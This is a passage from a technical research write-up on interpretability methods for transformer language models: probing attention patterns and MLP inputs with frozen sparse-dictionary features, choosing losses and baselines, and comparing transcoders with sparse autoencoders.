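Most of the feature pairs in a full matrix will be rare or absent in the training data, so a probe with a full matrix can easily overfit to chance patterns. It can also compute things that the head can't, because the head's own matrix $W_Q^\top W_K$ has rank at most $d_{\text{head}} = 64$. A probe that succeeds only at a much higher rank uses information that the head could not have used in that form, so $d_{\text{head}}$ is a sensible default for the probe's rank.

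The diagonal form is simple, and Jermyn and colleagues use it in their QK diagonalization. But they learn separate query and key features, so the $i$-th query feature can mean "this is Mary" while the $i$-th key feature means "the token after Mary". A diagonal probe on a single frozen dictionary has to use the same features for both tokens. It can express "names attend to names", but not induction, which needs two different features to interact. The score from $M$ is also the same when the two tokens swap places, so only the other terms can distinguish the query from the key. A diagonal probe may therefore do badly because of these restrictions, even if the features are good.

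Lee, Belinkov and colleagues studied when diagonal interactions arise by themselves in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026). They trained single attention heads to retrieve an item that matched a query on two hidden variables, each with several coordinates. When the head had enough dimensions for all the coordinates, each coordinate in the query interacted almost entirely with the same coordinate in the key. When it had too few, it packed the variables into a shared space, and interactions appeared away from the diagonal. A head in a language model plausibly handles more features than it has dimensions, which favours a low-rank form over a diagonal one. Lee and colleagues leave open how often this happens in real models.

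Only a few of the many possible feature pairs may matter. In an example text, *Interactions between crosscoder features* finds that one pair of features interacts far more strongly than any other pair active at the two positions. The paired-dictionary project measured this over whole layers of GPT-2 small. After training its dictionaries, it trained a mask over about 69 million combinations of query feature, key feature and head, with a penalty for each combination kept. The mask kept between 25,000 and 51,000 combinations, fewer than one in a thousand, and the reconstructed patterns stayed close to the originals. A full $M$ with a sparsity penalty is therefore another reasonable option, and it is easier to interpret than a low-rank matrix because each remaining entry corresponds to one pair of features.

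Liu and Deng skip training $M$ and calculate the interaction of two features directly from their decoder directions and the head's weights. A trained $M$ can use a correlated feature in place of one that the dictionary lacks, so it better measures what information the features carry but is less reliable for identifying which of them the head reads.

### Choosing a loss

The probe can learn by minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true row and its prediction,

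$$\mathrm{KL}(A_t\,\Vert\,\hat A_t)=\sum_{s\le t}A_{t,s}\ln\frac{A_{t,s}}{\hat A_{t,s}}$$

or by minimising the squared error $\sum_s (A_{t,s}-\hat A_{t,s})^2$. The natural logarithm gives the KL divergence in units called nats. The paired-dictionary project trained its mask with KL divergence.

Both losses compare weights after the softmax rather than raw scores. Suppose a row has one token with a score of 5 and two others with scores of −5 and −9. The other two receive practically no attention, so the gap of 4 between their scores doesn't affect the model, but a probe trained to match raw scores would still be penalized for getting that gap wrong.

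The losses differ mostly in how they treat small weights. If a token's true weight is 0.05 and the probe predicts 0.001, that token adds about 0.0024 to the squared error, which is easy to overlook. Its term in the KL divergence is $0.05\ln 50$, or about 0.20 nats. (The 0.049 that the probe put elsewhere can offset some of this, but never all of it.)

Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, had the same problem when training a network to fill in missing pieces of attention patterns. A few tokens receive most of the attention in any head, and these dominated the reconstruction loss. They took the logarithm of every attention weight before training, and an identical network trained without that step produced corrupted patches. For a probe, KL divergence seems a better compromise than a plain log scale. It also compares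 logarithms, but multiplies each difference by the true weight, so confusing 0.0001 with 0.00001 adds little to the loss.

### The head's average pattern as a baseline

Suppose a head at the third position of a text attends with weights (0.80, 0.15, 0.05), and that its average row at this position over many other texts is (0.75, 0.15, 0.10). These numbers are invented, but a head with a strong preference for the first token could easily produce them. The average involves no features and nothing about the current text. Its KL divergence from the true row is

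$$0.80\ln\frac{0.80}{0.75}+0.15\ln\frac{0.15}{0.15}+0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.10}\approx 0.017 \text{ nats}$$

A uniform guess of one third for each token has a divergence of about 0.486 nats. If we measure skill as the share of the gap between the uniform guess and a perfect prediction, the average already scores

$$1-\frac{0.017}{0.486}\approx 0.965$$

So a lookup table closes about 96% of the gap. With squared error it closes over 98%.

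*Spatial Induction Heads* reports a skill score against a uniform guess, $1-\mathrm{KL}_{\text{probe}}/\mathrm{KL}_{\text{uniform}}$, for probes that predict distributions over the next token. For attention patterns, almost any prediction gets a high score on this measure. The table below shows this score for the same row, along with a score that uses the head's average as the baseline.

| Prediction | KL (nats) | Skill above uniform | Skill above the head's average |
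|---|---|---|---|
| Average row: (0.75, 0.15, 0.10) | 0.0170 | 96.5% | 0% |
| Probe A: (0.72, 0.17, 0.11) | 0.0261 | 94.6% | −54% |
| Probe B: (0.79, 0.15, 0.06) | 0.0009 | 99.8% | 94% |

Probe A predicts worse than using no features, while probe B predicts nearly everything that distinguishes this text from the average one. Measured against the uniform baseline, though, both probes look excellent and score about five points apart.

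There is good evidence that average attention patterns capture a lot in real models. In *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022) replaced each head's attention patterns with their average over a corpus in six models from the BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa families. They then trained small classifiers on the models' internal vectors. Across six language tasks, performance fell by only 8% on average when every head had a constant pattern, and replacing half of the heads usually made no major difference. About 90% of the average patterns they examined in RoBERTa-base had a strong diagonal, with tokens attending to themselves or their neighbours. About 40% of the heads put most of their weight on special tokens that mark the beginning or end of the input.

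The average has to be specific to each head. At finding the names of people and places, RoBERTa-base scored 0.92 with its normal attention and 0.89 with each head's own average, but only 0.77 when all heads shared one pattern that faded with distance. The variation that averaging removes still carries some useful information, since average patterns cut the model's score for judging whether sentences are grammatical from 0.47 to 0.31. The models tested are older encoders, which read text in both directions. Hassid and colleagues found that better models lost more when average patterns replaced their normal attention, so these figures may understate how much current language models rely on content.

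For a language model that reads left to right, let $C_{t,s}$ be the average weight that the head gives position $s$ from position $t$ in the training documents. Among all predictions that ignore the text, $C$ has the lowest average KL divergence on those documents, and also the lowest average squared error. It can go straight into the probe in place of the terms for distance and the first token:

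$$\hat S_{t,s}=\ln C_{t,s}+f_t^\top M f_s+c^\top f_s$$

When $M$ and $c$ are zero, the softmax returns exactly $C$, so the probe starts at the baseline. If it predicts attention better than $C$ on new documents, the features must have added information beyond position.

One overall score can still mislead, because most rows may be close to the average while the interesting behaviour happens in a few. Suppose the same head occasionally finds a match and attends with weights (0.10, 0.15, 0.75). Predicting the average row then gives a KL divergence of 1.31 nats, far worse than the 0.37 from a uniform guess. If one row in twenty looks like this and the rest look like the earlier example, the matching rows account for about 80% of the baseline's total loss. A probe could predict all the ordinary rows perfectly, do no better than the average pattern on the matching rows, and still have an overall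 skill of 20%. A test of whether features explain content-based attention should score the probe on the matching rows, where its skill is zero.

It therefore makes sense to report separately the rows that depart most from $C$, for example the tenth with the largest KL divergence from it. The selection should use only the true patterns, so that every feature group is tested on the same rows. Skill will tend to look higher on this subset because the rows were chosen where the baseline fails, so the useful comparison is between feature groups within the subset.

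Some heads' attention patterns barely change from one text to another, so the baseline's loss, which is the denominator of the skill score, is close to zero. If the baseline's loss is 0.001 nats and the probe's is 0.002, the skill is −100% even though both predictions are nearly perfect. Summing the losses over all heads before dividing keeps these heads from having too much influence on a layer's score. Individual scores are still worth reporting alongside the baseline's loss for each head.

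### Features trained to reproduce patterns

Several projects have tried to predict attention patterns, some with good results, but most trained their features for that purpose. This approach can show that a small set of features is enough to describe a head, but it can't validate a claim about existing features, because the training directly optimised the result that the test would measure. Testing on new documents doesn't solve this, since it checks only that the fit generalises.

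The paired query and key dictionaries for GPT-2 small are the most successful example. The researchers trained them on layers 2, 6 and 10, and each dictionary averaged only 14 to 20 active features per token. Putting the reconstructed patterns back into the model recovered almost all of the performance it lost when the researchers removed the patterns. This comparison is fairly lenient, because removing the patterns did limited damage compared with removing other components. It provides little evidence about whether the features capture the rows that differ from a head's average.

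QK diagonalization has had less success. Jermyn and colleagues struggled to reduce the normalised squared error to about 0.25 while keeping the number of active features well below the head's dimension. How bad an error of 0.25 is depends on the normaliser. If the squared error is divided by the variance around the head's average pattern, the features would explain three quarters of what a constant pattern misses. If it is divided by the total of the squared weights, the invented average row above would already score below 0.01.

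In almost every version they tried, roughly 1,000 induction features did nearly all the predicting, and adding more features didn't reduce the error. When they trained on one head at a time, the other features were usually dead. When they trained on all the heads in a layer together, about half of the extra features added to the attention scores and half subtracted from them, with no net benefit. The induction features were often quite specific. For example, one handled surnames and another handled syllables in words starting with C or K.

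Jermyn and colleagues suspect the architecture caused the problem, because each query feature was a single direction that could interact with only one key feature. They have since switched to features that span several directions. Their results are preliminary but are another reason not to rely on a diagonal probe.

Katzy and colleagues' network predicts attention patterns without using the language model's features. It treats a 256-by-256 pattern as an image, hides half of its patches, and reconstructs them from the visible half. They trained one version for each of three sizes of StarCoder2, a language model for code, each on 72 million patterns from Java files. A network's loss was between 0.0071 and 0.0076 on patterns from the model it had trained on, and between 0.0076 and 0.0101 on patterns from the other two sizes. Most of these differences are small compared with the spread between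 individual patterns.

This result matters for probe design, although it doesn't test a dictionary or a claim about a branch. One part of a pattern is evidently enough to predict much of the rest, even in a model the network wasn't trained on. A probe that receives any of the true attention weights as input, such as the previous row, could therefore predict well without using its features. The evidence is somewhat limited because all the patterns came from code, and Katzy and colleagues trained only on cases where the language model had predicted correctly.

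### Tests of features that already exist

Validation requires features trained without the attention patterns. *Experiments with Sparse Autoencoders on Attention Heads*, the write-up of a two-week research sprint, comes close to meeting this requirement. The researcher trained ordinary sparse autoencoders on the query and key vectors of individual heads, then computed attention patterns from the reconstructed vectors. This required no trained probe because the head's own dot product gave the scores.

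In a two-layer model without MLPs, the reconstruction worked well. Given the prompt "Mr and Mrs Dursley were perfectly normal. Mr D", the original model predicted "urs" with a probability of 0.89. Replacing the attention pattern of an induction head with the reconstructed one gave 0.88. Removing a single key-side feature, which meant "this token follows D", reduced the probability to 0.008. Keeping only that feature, out of around 100 active ones, gave 0.78.

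The same prompt gave a much worse result in GPT-2 small. An induction head's attention weight on the earlier "urs" fell from 0.63 to 0.13 after reconstruction. Yet the dictionary for that head's queries recovered 97.6% of the model's performance by the usual loss-based measure. One likely reason is that GPT-2 small has several induction heads, so the others can compensate when one fails. A dictionary can therefore preserve the model's predictions without preserving where a particular head attends, so the attention pattern has to be tested separately. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) approximates GPT-2 small's query, key and value matrices with an error below 4% in every layer, but still compares the resulting attention pattern with the original head's.

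The sprint also shows why the positional baseline is necessary. In the two-layer model, almost every feature of a head that attends to the previous token corresponded to one fixed position in the text. For example, a query feature for position 40 matched a key feature for position 39. Together, these features reproduced the head's pattern. A probe using them would do much better than a uniform guess but barely better than the head's average pattern, which already contains the same positional information. In GPT-2 small, each feature of a similar head was spread over 10 to 20 positions, so the overlap with position is harder to notice.

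In the paired-dictionary project's rough comparison, ordinary reconstruction used 16,000 features and the paired dictionaries used 2,400. This suggests that features not trained on attention patterns can still predict those patterns, but that it takes more features to do so. A probe that compares an attention group with a general-purpose group should therefore use the same number of features for both, or show how the score changes with that number.

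*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* runs a larger test using existing residual-stream features. For each head in GPT-2 small, it takes 100 features of the head's output and tries to predict when each is active, using pairs of input features. One feature in each pair is on the querying token and the other is on an earlier token. The head's weights determine which pairs should count. About 100 pairs were enough to describe most of the output features well, although predictions were generally worse in later layers.

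This tests features that were available beforehand, but it predicts the head's output, not the attention pattern. It is also easier than predicting on ordinary text, because half of the examples are a feature's strongest activations and the feature is inactive in the other half. Most of the output features had a distractor, an input feature that received more attention than the expected one and pushed the output the other way. The presence of a matching pair is therefore not enough to predict the attention weight. An attention-pattern probe has to compare all the tokens in the row, which is why it needs the softmax.

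Jermyn and colleagues ran the experiment closest to a trained probe on frozen features, though again with a different target. They trained a sparse autoencoder alongside a decoder that moved its features between positions, with each feature using one of the model's own heads. The decoder's errors could not change the features, so the features remained those of an ordinary autoencoder. They compared these features with ones trained for the moving task under the same one-head limit. The ordinary features did somewhat better when very few were active and the error was high, and otherwise did about as well or substantially worse.

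That gap suggests that ordinary features are not the best units for describing attention, but the decoder received the true attention patterns and only had to learn what information moved along them. None of these studies trains a probe to predict the patterns from frozen features and scores it against each head's average pattern, so the evidence that existing features predict content-based attention still comes mainly from a few prompts and from indirect targets.

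## Reconstructing the MLP input from features

The MLP-input probe is a linear regression from frozen feature activations to the MLP's input vector. Its score depends heavily on which version of that vector is the target and on how errors are measured. Two reasonable choices can produce opposite rankings of the same feature groups.

### Choosing the target

In a sequential layer, the reconstruction target could be the raw vector after attention, $m_t = x_t + a_t$; its normalised form, $u_t$; or just $a_t$, the part that attention added.

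The raw vector suits a linear probe because the residual stream is a sum of components. However, squared error gives more weight to long vectors. Suppose a text has 256 tokens and the vector at the first token is 20 times as long as each of the others (an invented figure, though first-token vectors often are unusually long). The first token then contributes 400 units of squared length and the other 255 tokens contribute one unit each. About 61% of the total comes from the first position, where the vector may be much the same in every text.

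Normalisation removes this imbalance, and $u_t$ is also what the MLP actually receives. Dunefsky and colleagues trained their transcoders on the normalised vector for GPT-2 small and two Pythia models. However, the normalisation divides each vector by its own length $\sigma_t$, and a linear probe can't perform that division. A code that represents $m_t$ perfectly could therefore still lose points on $u_t$. A simple compromise is to predict $m_t$ and divide each token's error by the true length:

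$$\hat m_t = Bf_t + b, \qquad e_t = \frac{m_t-\hat m_t}{\sigma_t}$$

The error $e_t$ is then on the scale that the MLP sees, and every token counts about equally.

Using $a_t$ as the target removes the variance that the MLP input inherits from earlier layers, so the probe tests only whether the features contain what this layer's heads have just added. In a parallel layer, $a_t$ makes no sense as a target for an MLP probe because the MLP doesn't read it.

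### Fitting the map and scoring it

Training chooses $B$ and $b$ to minimise

$$\sum_t \lVert e_t\rVert^2 + \rho\lVert B\rVert^2$$

where the second term discourages large weights. For a dictionary of 24,576 features on GPT-2 small, $B$ has about 18.9 million entries. A feature that is active on one token in 100,000 appears only about ten times in a million tokens, so without the penalty its column of $B$ would mostly fit noise. As with attention patterns, the test documents must be separate from the training documents.

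If the dictionary was trained to reconstruct this same vector, its decoder can serve as $B$. A refitted map usually scores higher because the features in a group can partly replace the missing ones. For example, if a group contains the repeated-name feature but no general feature for names, the refitted column for repeated names can also include the average direction of a name. Scoring a group with both maps shows how much of its score depends on this substitution.

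The basic score is the share of variance explained:

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_t\lVert e_t\rVert^2}{\sum_t\lVert (m_t-\bar m)/\sigma_t\rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar m$ is the best constant prediction. Without it, the probe would get credit for any component that is the same on every token. Some papers report the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is $1-R^2$.

Most of $m_t$ was already in the stream before attention, so the score needs a baseline that predicts $m_t$ with a linear map fitted to $x_t$ alone. A second probe receives both $x_t$ and the features, and the score should measure how much of the baseline's remaining error the features remove. The figures in this example are invented.

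| Input to the probe | $R^2$ from features alone | $R^2$ with $x_t$ added | Gain over baseline | Share of remaining error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_t$ only | – | 0.930 | – | – |
| Group A | 0.940 | 0.945 | 0.015 | 21% |
| Group B | 0.800 | 0.965 | 0.035 | 50% |

Group A reconstructs the whole vector better, but group B contains more of the information missing from $x_t$. The results in the last column are the same whether the target is $m_t$ or $a_t$, because a linear probe that is also given $x_t$ can add or subtract it. If the probe's weights on $x_t$ are not penalized, its errors on the two targets are exactly equal.

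The gain depends on where in the layer the features come from. In the sentence about Maria, suppose an induction head copies information about "phoned" to the second "Maria". A dictionary trained on vectors after attention could have a feature for that information, but one that takes $x_t$ as input can't, because the information reaches that position only when the head runs. Jermyn and colleagues met the same limit when designing dictionaries for attention outputs, which the residual stream at a single position does not fully predict. Features computed from $x_t$ can still beat the linear baseline a little, since their activations are nonlinear functions of $x_t$, but this gain does not mean they contain information that attention moved. Feature groups taken from different points in the layer are therefore not comparable on this measure.

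A good score means that the information is linearly available, so the MLP's neurons can read it, but they may not, because the residual stream also carries information that other components use. If an early layer writes a feature that only a much later attention head reads, the feature is present in every MLP input in between, and it helps the probe at each of those layers even if none of their MLPs responds to it.

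### Where squared error misleads

Squared error counts a component by its size, and size can be a poor guide to importance. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines an extreme case, in which a few values in the residual stream are far larger than the rest. It splits each feature's contribution to a reconstruction into a part parallel to the massive activations and a part orthogonal to them, then removes one part at a time and measures the increase in the model's loss. For the 50 most influential features in GPT-2, the increases from removing the parallel parts one by one summed to 0.055 nats per prediction. For the orthogonal parts, the sum was 4.713. Across nine models, the orthogonal sum was between 71% and 107% of the effect of removing whole contributions. (The effects need not add up, so a figure above 100% is possible.)

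The large component sometimes matters, though. In Qwen-2.5-7B, removing the parallel parts of the top 50 features one at a time raised the loss by a total of 0.276 nats, but removing all 50 at once raised it by 4.433. Removing the orthogonal parts together raised it by 1.982. The features evidently shared the large component, so removing one feature's portion did little damage. A score computed after deleting the largest directions would miss this effect.

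Squared error is more reliable when the dictionaries being compared differ only in size. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) finds a clean power law between squared error and the damage to a model's predictions when L0 is fixed and only the number of features changes. The relation is weaker when comparing different methods. The paper also finds that autoencoders that keep a fixed number of features active improved on earlier methods more in the model's loss than in squared error.

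Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) show in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that explaining more variance does not necessarily preserve more of the model's behaviour. They kept only the most active neurons of an MLP in Gemma 3 4B and trained a linear map to correct the output. Replacing the MLP with this version changed the model's predictions less, as measured by KL divergence, than replacing it with a transcoder, even though the transcoder had a much lower FVU. Adding further terms to the neurons' reconstruction improved FVU but not KL divergence. Part of the neurons' advantage may come from the correction, which was trained on KL divergence as well as FVU, while the usual transcoder loss includes only squared error and sparsity. The comparison also concerns the MLP's output rather than its input.

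### Weighting errors by what the MLP reads

The first remedy is to measure the error after the MLP's first weight matrix, $W_{\text{in}}$:

$$R^2_W = 1-\frac{\sum_t\lVert W_{\text{in}}\,e_t\rVert^2}{\sum_t\lVert W_{\text{in}}(m_t-\bar m)/\sigma_t\rVert^2}$$

Here $W_{\text{in}}$ includes the normalisation's learned rescaling of each coordinate, and $\bar m$ is again the best constant prediction. In the earlier example, two missing components of length 3 each added 9 to the squared error, although the first matrix multiplied one by 2 and the other by 0.1. With weighting, the component multiplied by 2 adds 36 and the other adds 0.09.

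Many recent models have gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two linear readings of the input after passing one of them through an activation function. Shabalin and Piotrowski write the two matrices as $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$. Stacking them into one tall matrix gives the corresponding weighted error:

$$\lVert W_{\text{gate}}e_t\rVert^2+\lVert W_{\text{up}}e_t\rVert^2$$

This weighting follows from the MLP's equations, but no published test of feature groups seems to use it.

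Weighting the error affects the probe's score more than the probe itself. If $W_{\text{in}}$ maps no nonzero vector to zero and training does not penalise $B$, the same $B$ minimises both the plain and the weighted error, because each coordinate of the target has its own row of $B$ and improving one need not make another worse. The weights do affect training if it penalises $B$ or limits its rank.

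The weighted error still treats every neuron alike, including those that are off and would stay off despite the error.

### Running the real MLP on the reconstruction

The second remedy takes the neurons' state into account by running them. The model's own normalisation turns the prediction into an input for the MLP, $\hat u_t = \mathrm{LN}(\hat m_t)$, and the output error is

$$1-R^2_{\text{out}}=\frac{\sum_t\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(u_t)-\mathrm{MLP}(\hat u_t)\rVert^2}{\sum_t\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(u_t)-\overline{\mathrm{MLP}}\rVert^2}$$

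where $\overline{\mathrm{MLP}}$ is the MLP's average output. The normalisation step matters because regression predictions shrink towards the mean. A linear probe with an $R^2$ of 0.8 produces predictions with only about 80% of the target's variance. Without renormalisation, the MLP would receive vectors shorter than any it normally sees, and some of the output error would come from that.

To measure the effect on the model's predictions, the reconstruction goes only to the MLP, and the residual stream continues unchanged:

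$$\hat x'_t = m_t+\mathrm{MLP}(\hat u_t)$$

The rest of the model then runs as usual, and the researcher records the increase in next-token loss. Replacing $m_t$ itself would also corrupt the input to every later layer, so the increase in loss would no longer be specific to this MLP.

Next-token loss can miss damage that other components compensate for, as it did for the induction head in GPT-2 small whose attention pattern collapsed after reconstruction. Loss can also stay the same when some predictions get better and others get worse. The KL divergence between the original and altered predictions detects this second problem, and $R^2_{\text{out}}$ detects both because it compares the MLP's original and altered outputs before any other component can compensate.

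A small loss increase means that the reconstruction keeps enough of the input for the MLP to work nearly as well on the test text, but it doesn't show which features were needed. The increase can be small even if the group includes hundreds of features irrelevant to the MLP.

### Why "loss recovered" looks flattering

Papers often convert the loss increase into a percentage. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) defines loss recovered as

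$$1-\frac{\mathrm{CE}_{\text{recon}}-\mathrm{CE}_{\text{clean}}}{\mathrm{CE}_{\text{zero}}-\mathrm{CE}_{\text{clean}}}$$

where CE is the cross-entropy loss on the next token. The three runs use the reconstruction, the original vector and a vector of zeros. A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and one that always outputs zero scores 0%.

The percentage depends on how high the model's loss is with zeros. Zeroing a single MLP's output removes one contribution among many, but zeroing the residual stream erases the token's embedding and everything earlier layers have computed, so the model has almost nothing left to predict from. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and guessing uniformly among them gives a loss of about 10.8 nats.

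Suppose the clean loss is 3.3 nats and the reconstruction raises it to 3.6. If deleting the residual stream gives a loss of 10.8, the reconstruction recovers $7.2/7.5 = 96\%$ of the increase. If the baseline is instead replacing one MLP's output with its average, which gives a loss of 3.7, the same reconstruction recovers only $0.1/0.4 = 25\%$.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports that a GPT-4 autoencoder with 16 million features scored 98.2% against a zeroed residual stream. With its reconstructions in place, however, GPT-4's loss matched that of a language model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The documentation for *GPT2 Small Residual Stream Sparse AutoEncoders* also warns that the score makes its dictionaries look better than they are, because the metric was originally used for autoencoders on MLPs. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still replaces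 the residual stream with zeros in its main check on the language model's behaviour.

For an MLP-input probe, a fairer baseline is the loss with the MLP's output replaced by its average, which Dunefsky and colleagues used as their worst case. A stricter baseline is the loss when the MLP receives the reconstruction from $x_t$ alone. If the stricter baseline's loss is 3.38 nats, the clean model's is 3.30, and adding the features gives 3.35, then the features close 0.03 of the 0.08-nat gap, or about 38%. Reporting the losses in nats alongside any percentage lets readers make their own comparisons.

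### Reading the input and imitating the computation

These remedies bring the probe closer to a transcoder's training objective. Because a transcoder can ignore whatever doesn't affect the MLP's output, its features may do worse than a general-purpose dictionary's on plain $R^2$ and better on $R^2_{\text{out}}$. None of the published comparisons below includes an MLP-input probe, so we don't know whether this happens in practice.

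Most of these studies compare transcoders with autoencoders trained on the MLP's output, so both methods approximate the same vector. Dunefsky and colleagues did this for GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B, with 32 times as many features as the model has dimensions. At a given L0, replacing the MLP's output with the transcoder's raised the loss no more than replacing it with the autoencoder's reconstruction, and sometimes less. The transcoders' advantage appeared to grow with model size. However, they tuned the learning rate only on transcoders, so better-tuned autoencoders might have matched them.

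The blind comparison of interpretability used a transcoder and an autoencoder trained on MLP inputs, both in layer 15 of Pythia-410M. The transcoder had an L0 of 44.04 and a loss of 3.35 nats, and the autoencoder had 47.85 and 3.36. The pair was chosen for similar performance, so the similar losses are no evidence that the methods perform equally well. Among the interpretable features, 16 of 38 from the autoencoder seemed to respond to a single token regardless of context, compared with 6 of 41 from the transcoder, which suggests that the two methods find different kinds of features. We would expect this difference if reconstructing the input rewards features for the token's identity, which takes up space in the residual stream whether or not the MLP uses it, but one layer of one model isn't enough to establish that explanation.

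Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, added a linear shortcut from input to output, which they call a skip connection:

$$f(u)=W_2\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_1u+b_1)+W_{\text{skip}}u+b_2$$

TopK keeps the $K$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero, so $K$ fixes L0. The shortcut handles the part of the MLP's behaviour that a linear map can capture. In the table, "detection" is an automated interpretability score, for which a language model reads a written explanation of a feature and judges which passages activate it. The autoencoders (SAE) again reconstruct MLP outputs. A dash means that Paulo and colleagues report no plain transcoder.

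| Model | L0 | Loss increase: SAE / transcoder / skip | Detection: SAE / transcoder / skip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32 | 1.10% / 1.23% / 0.73% | 70.2% / 78.7% / 80.9% |
| Pythia-160M | 64 | 0.79% / 1.46% / 0.59% | 67.2% / 77.5% / 81.1% |
| Pythia-410M | 32 | 0.49% / – / 0.43% | 72.7% / – / 83.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32 | 1.50% / – / 1.00% | 71.7% / – / 79.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 32 | 1.60% / – / 0.53% | 75.8% / – / 79.6% |

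Skip transcoders did best on both measures in every row. Plain transcoders were easier to interpret than autoencoders but damaged Pythia-160M's predictions more, which conflicts with what Dunefsky and colleagues found in their models. The shortcut in skip transcoders uses every dimension of the input on every token, which gives them an advantage that L0 doesn't measure. The shortcut also matters for a test of feature groups, because some of what the MLP uses may pass through it and never appear in the features.

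The results for individual layers also show that a reconstruction can miss much of the variance with little effect on the model's behaviour. In layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B, the autoencoder explained 20.9% of the variance in the MLP's output, but using it raised the loss by 2.1%. The skip transcoder explained 81.7% and raised the loss by 0.5%.

Paulo and colleagues also trained small classifiers on the features to detect properties of the text, such as its sentiment or language. Skip transcoders did about as well as autoencoders. This surprised the researchers, because transcoders aren't trained to keep information that doesn't affect the MLP's output. Skip transcoder features may therefore retain more of the input than one would expect from the loss, although detecting a few text properties is much easier than reconstructing the whole vector.

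*DifFRACT* (2026) repeated the comparison in an image-generation transformer, FLUX.1[schnell]. Transcoders had comparable or modestly lower error at the same L0 in all six settings tested.

Low error does not guarantee that a dictionary has found the units the MLP uses. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small language model on children's stories, with 8,192 neurons in each MLP but only 8 active at a time, so the true components of the MLP's output are known. An autoencoder trained on that output reached a normalised error of 0.038, yet its directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.465 with the closest true ones. A transcoder reached an error of 0.01 and a similarity of 0.709, even though it had the harder task of predicting the output without seeing it. Its form is almost the same as that of this unusual MLP, which could have helped it,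 but it still did better than the autoencoder when Korznikov and colleagues changed the number of active features or the sparsity mechanism.

In ordinary models, transcoders also match the MLP's outputs better than they match its internal computation. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the Jacobians of an MLP and its transcoder in Gemma 3 4B (the matrices that describe how small changes to the input change the output) and found a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. Nearly all of that similarity came from transcoder features that closely matched a single neuron, and the remaining features alone reached about 0.05. Training on the MLP's output is therefore weak evidence that the MLP uses each of the resulting features.

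### Multitoken transcoders and the effect of the target

Multitoken transcoders show how the target can affect which features appear to belong to the MLP. An ordinary transcoder processes one position at a time. Jermyn and colleagues' version takes in the residual stream entering a layer across a whole text, and its features can move between positions.

An encoder first computes an activation $z_{s,i}$ for each feature $i$ at each source position $s$. Every feature also has a learned head loading vector $\lambda_i$, which combines the attention patterns of the layer's real heads into one pattern for that feature. A decoder direction $d_i$ then writes the result at the destination:

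$$P^{(i)}=\lambda_{i,0}\,I+\sum_h\lambda_{i,h}A^h, \qquad \hat y_t=b+\sum_i d_i\sum_{s\le t}P^{(i)}_{t,s}\,z_{s,i}$$

The identity matrix $I$ makes each position attend only to itself, so a feature that loads entirely on $I$ behaves like an ordinary transcoder feature. In the Maria sentence, a different feature might be active on "phoned", load mainly on the induction head, and write its direction at the second "Maria". A feature's loading vector can include several heads. When Jermyn and colleagues restricted each feature to one head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error.

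Training minimises the squared error plus a penalty on activations and a second penalty that keeps features from going permanently inactive.

In the experiment mentioned earlier, Jermyn and colleagues trained multitoken transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. Far fewer features attended only to their own token when the transcoders predicted the attention output alone than when they predicted the residual stream after the whole layer. The researchers attribute the remaining local features to heads that do some purely local computation, but they give no counts and describe the work as preliminary.

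Jermyn and colleagues interpret the local features as MLP-like. This is plausible when the target is the whole layer's output, which includes the MLP's output, but that target also includes $x_t$, which the residual connection carries past both branches. The dictionary must reproduce $x_t$ too, and the easiest way is with features that stay at their own position. Some of the local features may therefore copy the existing stream without representing anything the MLP computes. Using the layer's total update, $x'_t-x_t$, as the target would remove the need to copy $x_t$, but Jermyn and colleagues do not report that experiment.

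The same ambiguity affects the MLP-input probe. Features that describe the current token score well when the target is $m_t$, because the residual stream already contains that token's information, whereas features that carry information from earlier positions score better when the target is $a_t$. The same group of features in the same model can therefore look local, and so seem to belong to the MLP, under one target but not the other.

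## Controls that separate the probe from the features it tests

The target used to train features can determine their probe results. If one group of features was trained to reproduce attention patterns and another to reproduce MLP inputs, each will probably do best on its own target, regardless of how the model's attention and MLP branches use them. The table lists this and four other problems that can make a score misleading.

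| Problem | Why the score misleads | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The group's training loss contained the probe's target | The probe measures how well that training worked | Test on heads that training left out, or sort the features of one general-purpose dictionary into groups |
| The probe's gradients reach the encoder | The features change to suit the probe | Detach the gradients |
| The group's encoder contains attention of its own | Features at one position already hold information fetched from others | Give both groups the same access, and use the encoder's own attention weights as a baseline |
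| One group has more features or a higher L0 | The probe has more numbers to work with | Match width and L0, or compare scores at several values of L0 |
| The probe is strong enough to compute the answer | Both groups score well regardless of how they present the information | Vary the probe's capacity and add control tasks |

### Training targets and detached gradients

Solving the first problem requires testing on a target left out of training, not just on new documents. For attention, a researcher could train a group of features on six of the twelve heads in a layer of GPT-2 small and probe the other six. Heads of the same kind should stay in the same half, since two induction heads, for example, would have much the same patterns. There is no equally good option for the MLP, because a layer has only one MLP input and the next layer's MLP input consists largely of the same residual stream.

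A cleaner solution is to train one general-purpose autoencoder, so that every feature comes from the same loss, and then group the features using other evidence, such as how strongly each branch's weights read them. The probes then test a prediction that was not built into the training.

When a probe and a dictionary train together, gradients from the probe's errors can change the encoder until its features suit the probe. Detaching the gradients prevents this by treating the activations as fixed numbers, so the errors don't reach the encoder. Saving the activations before training the probe has the same effect.

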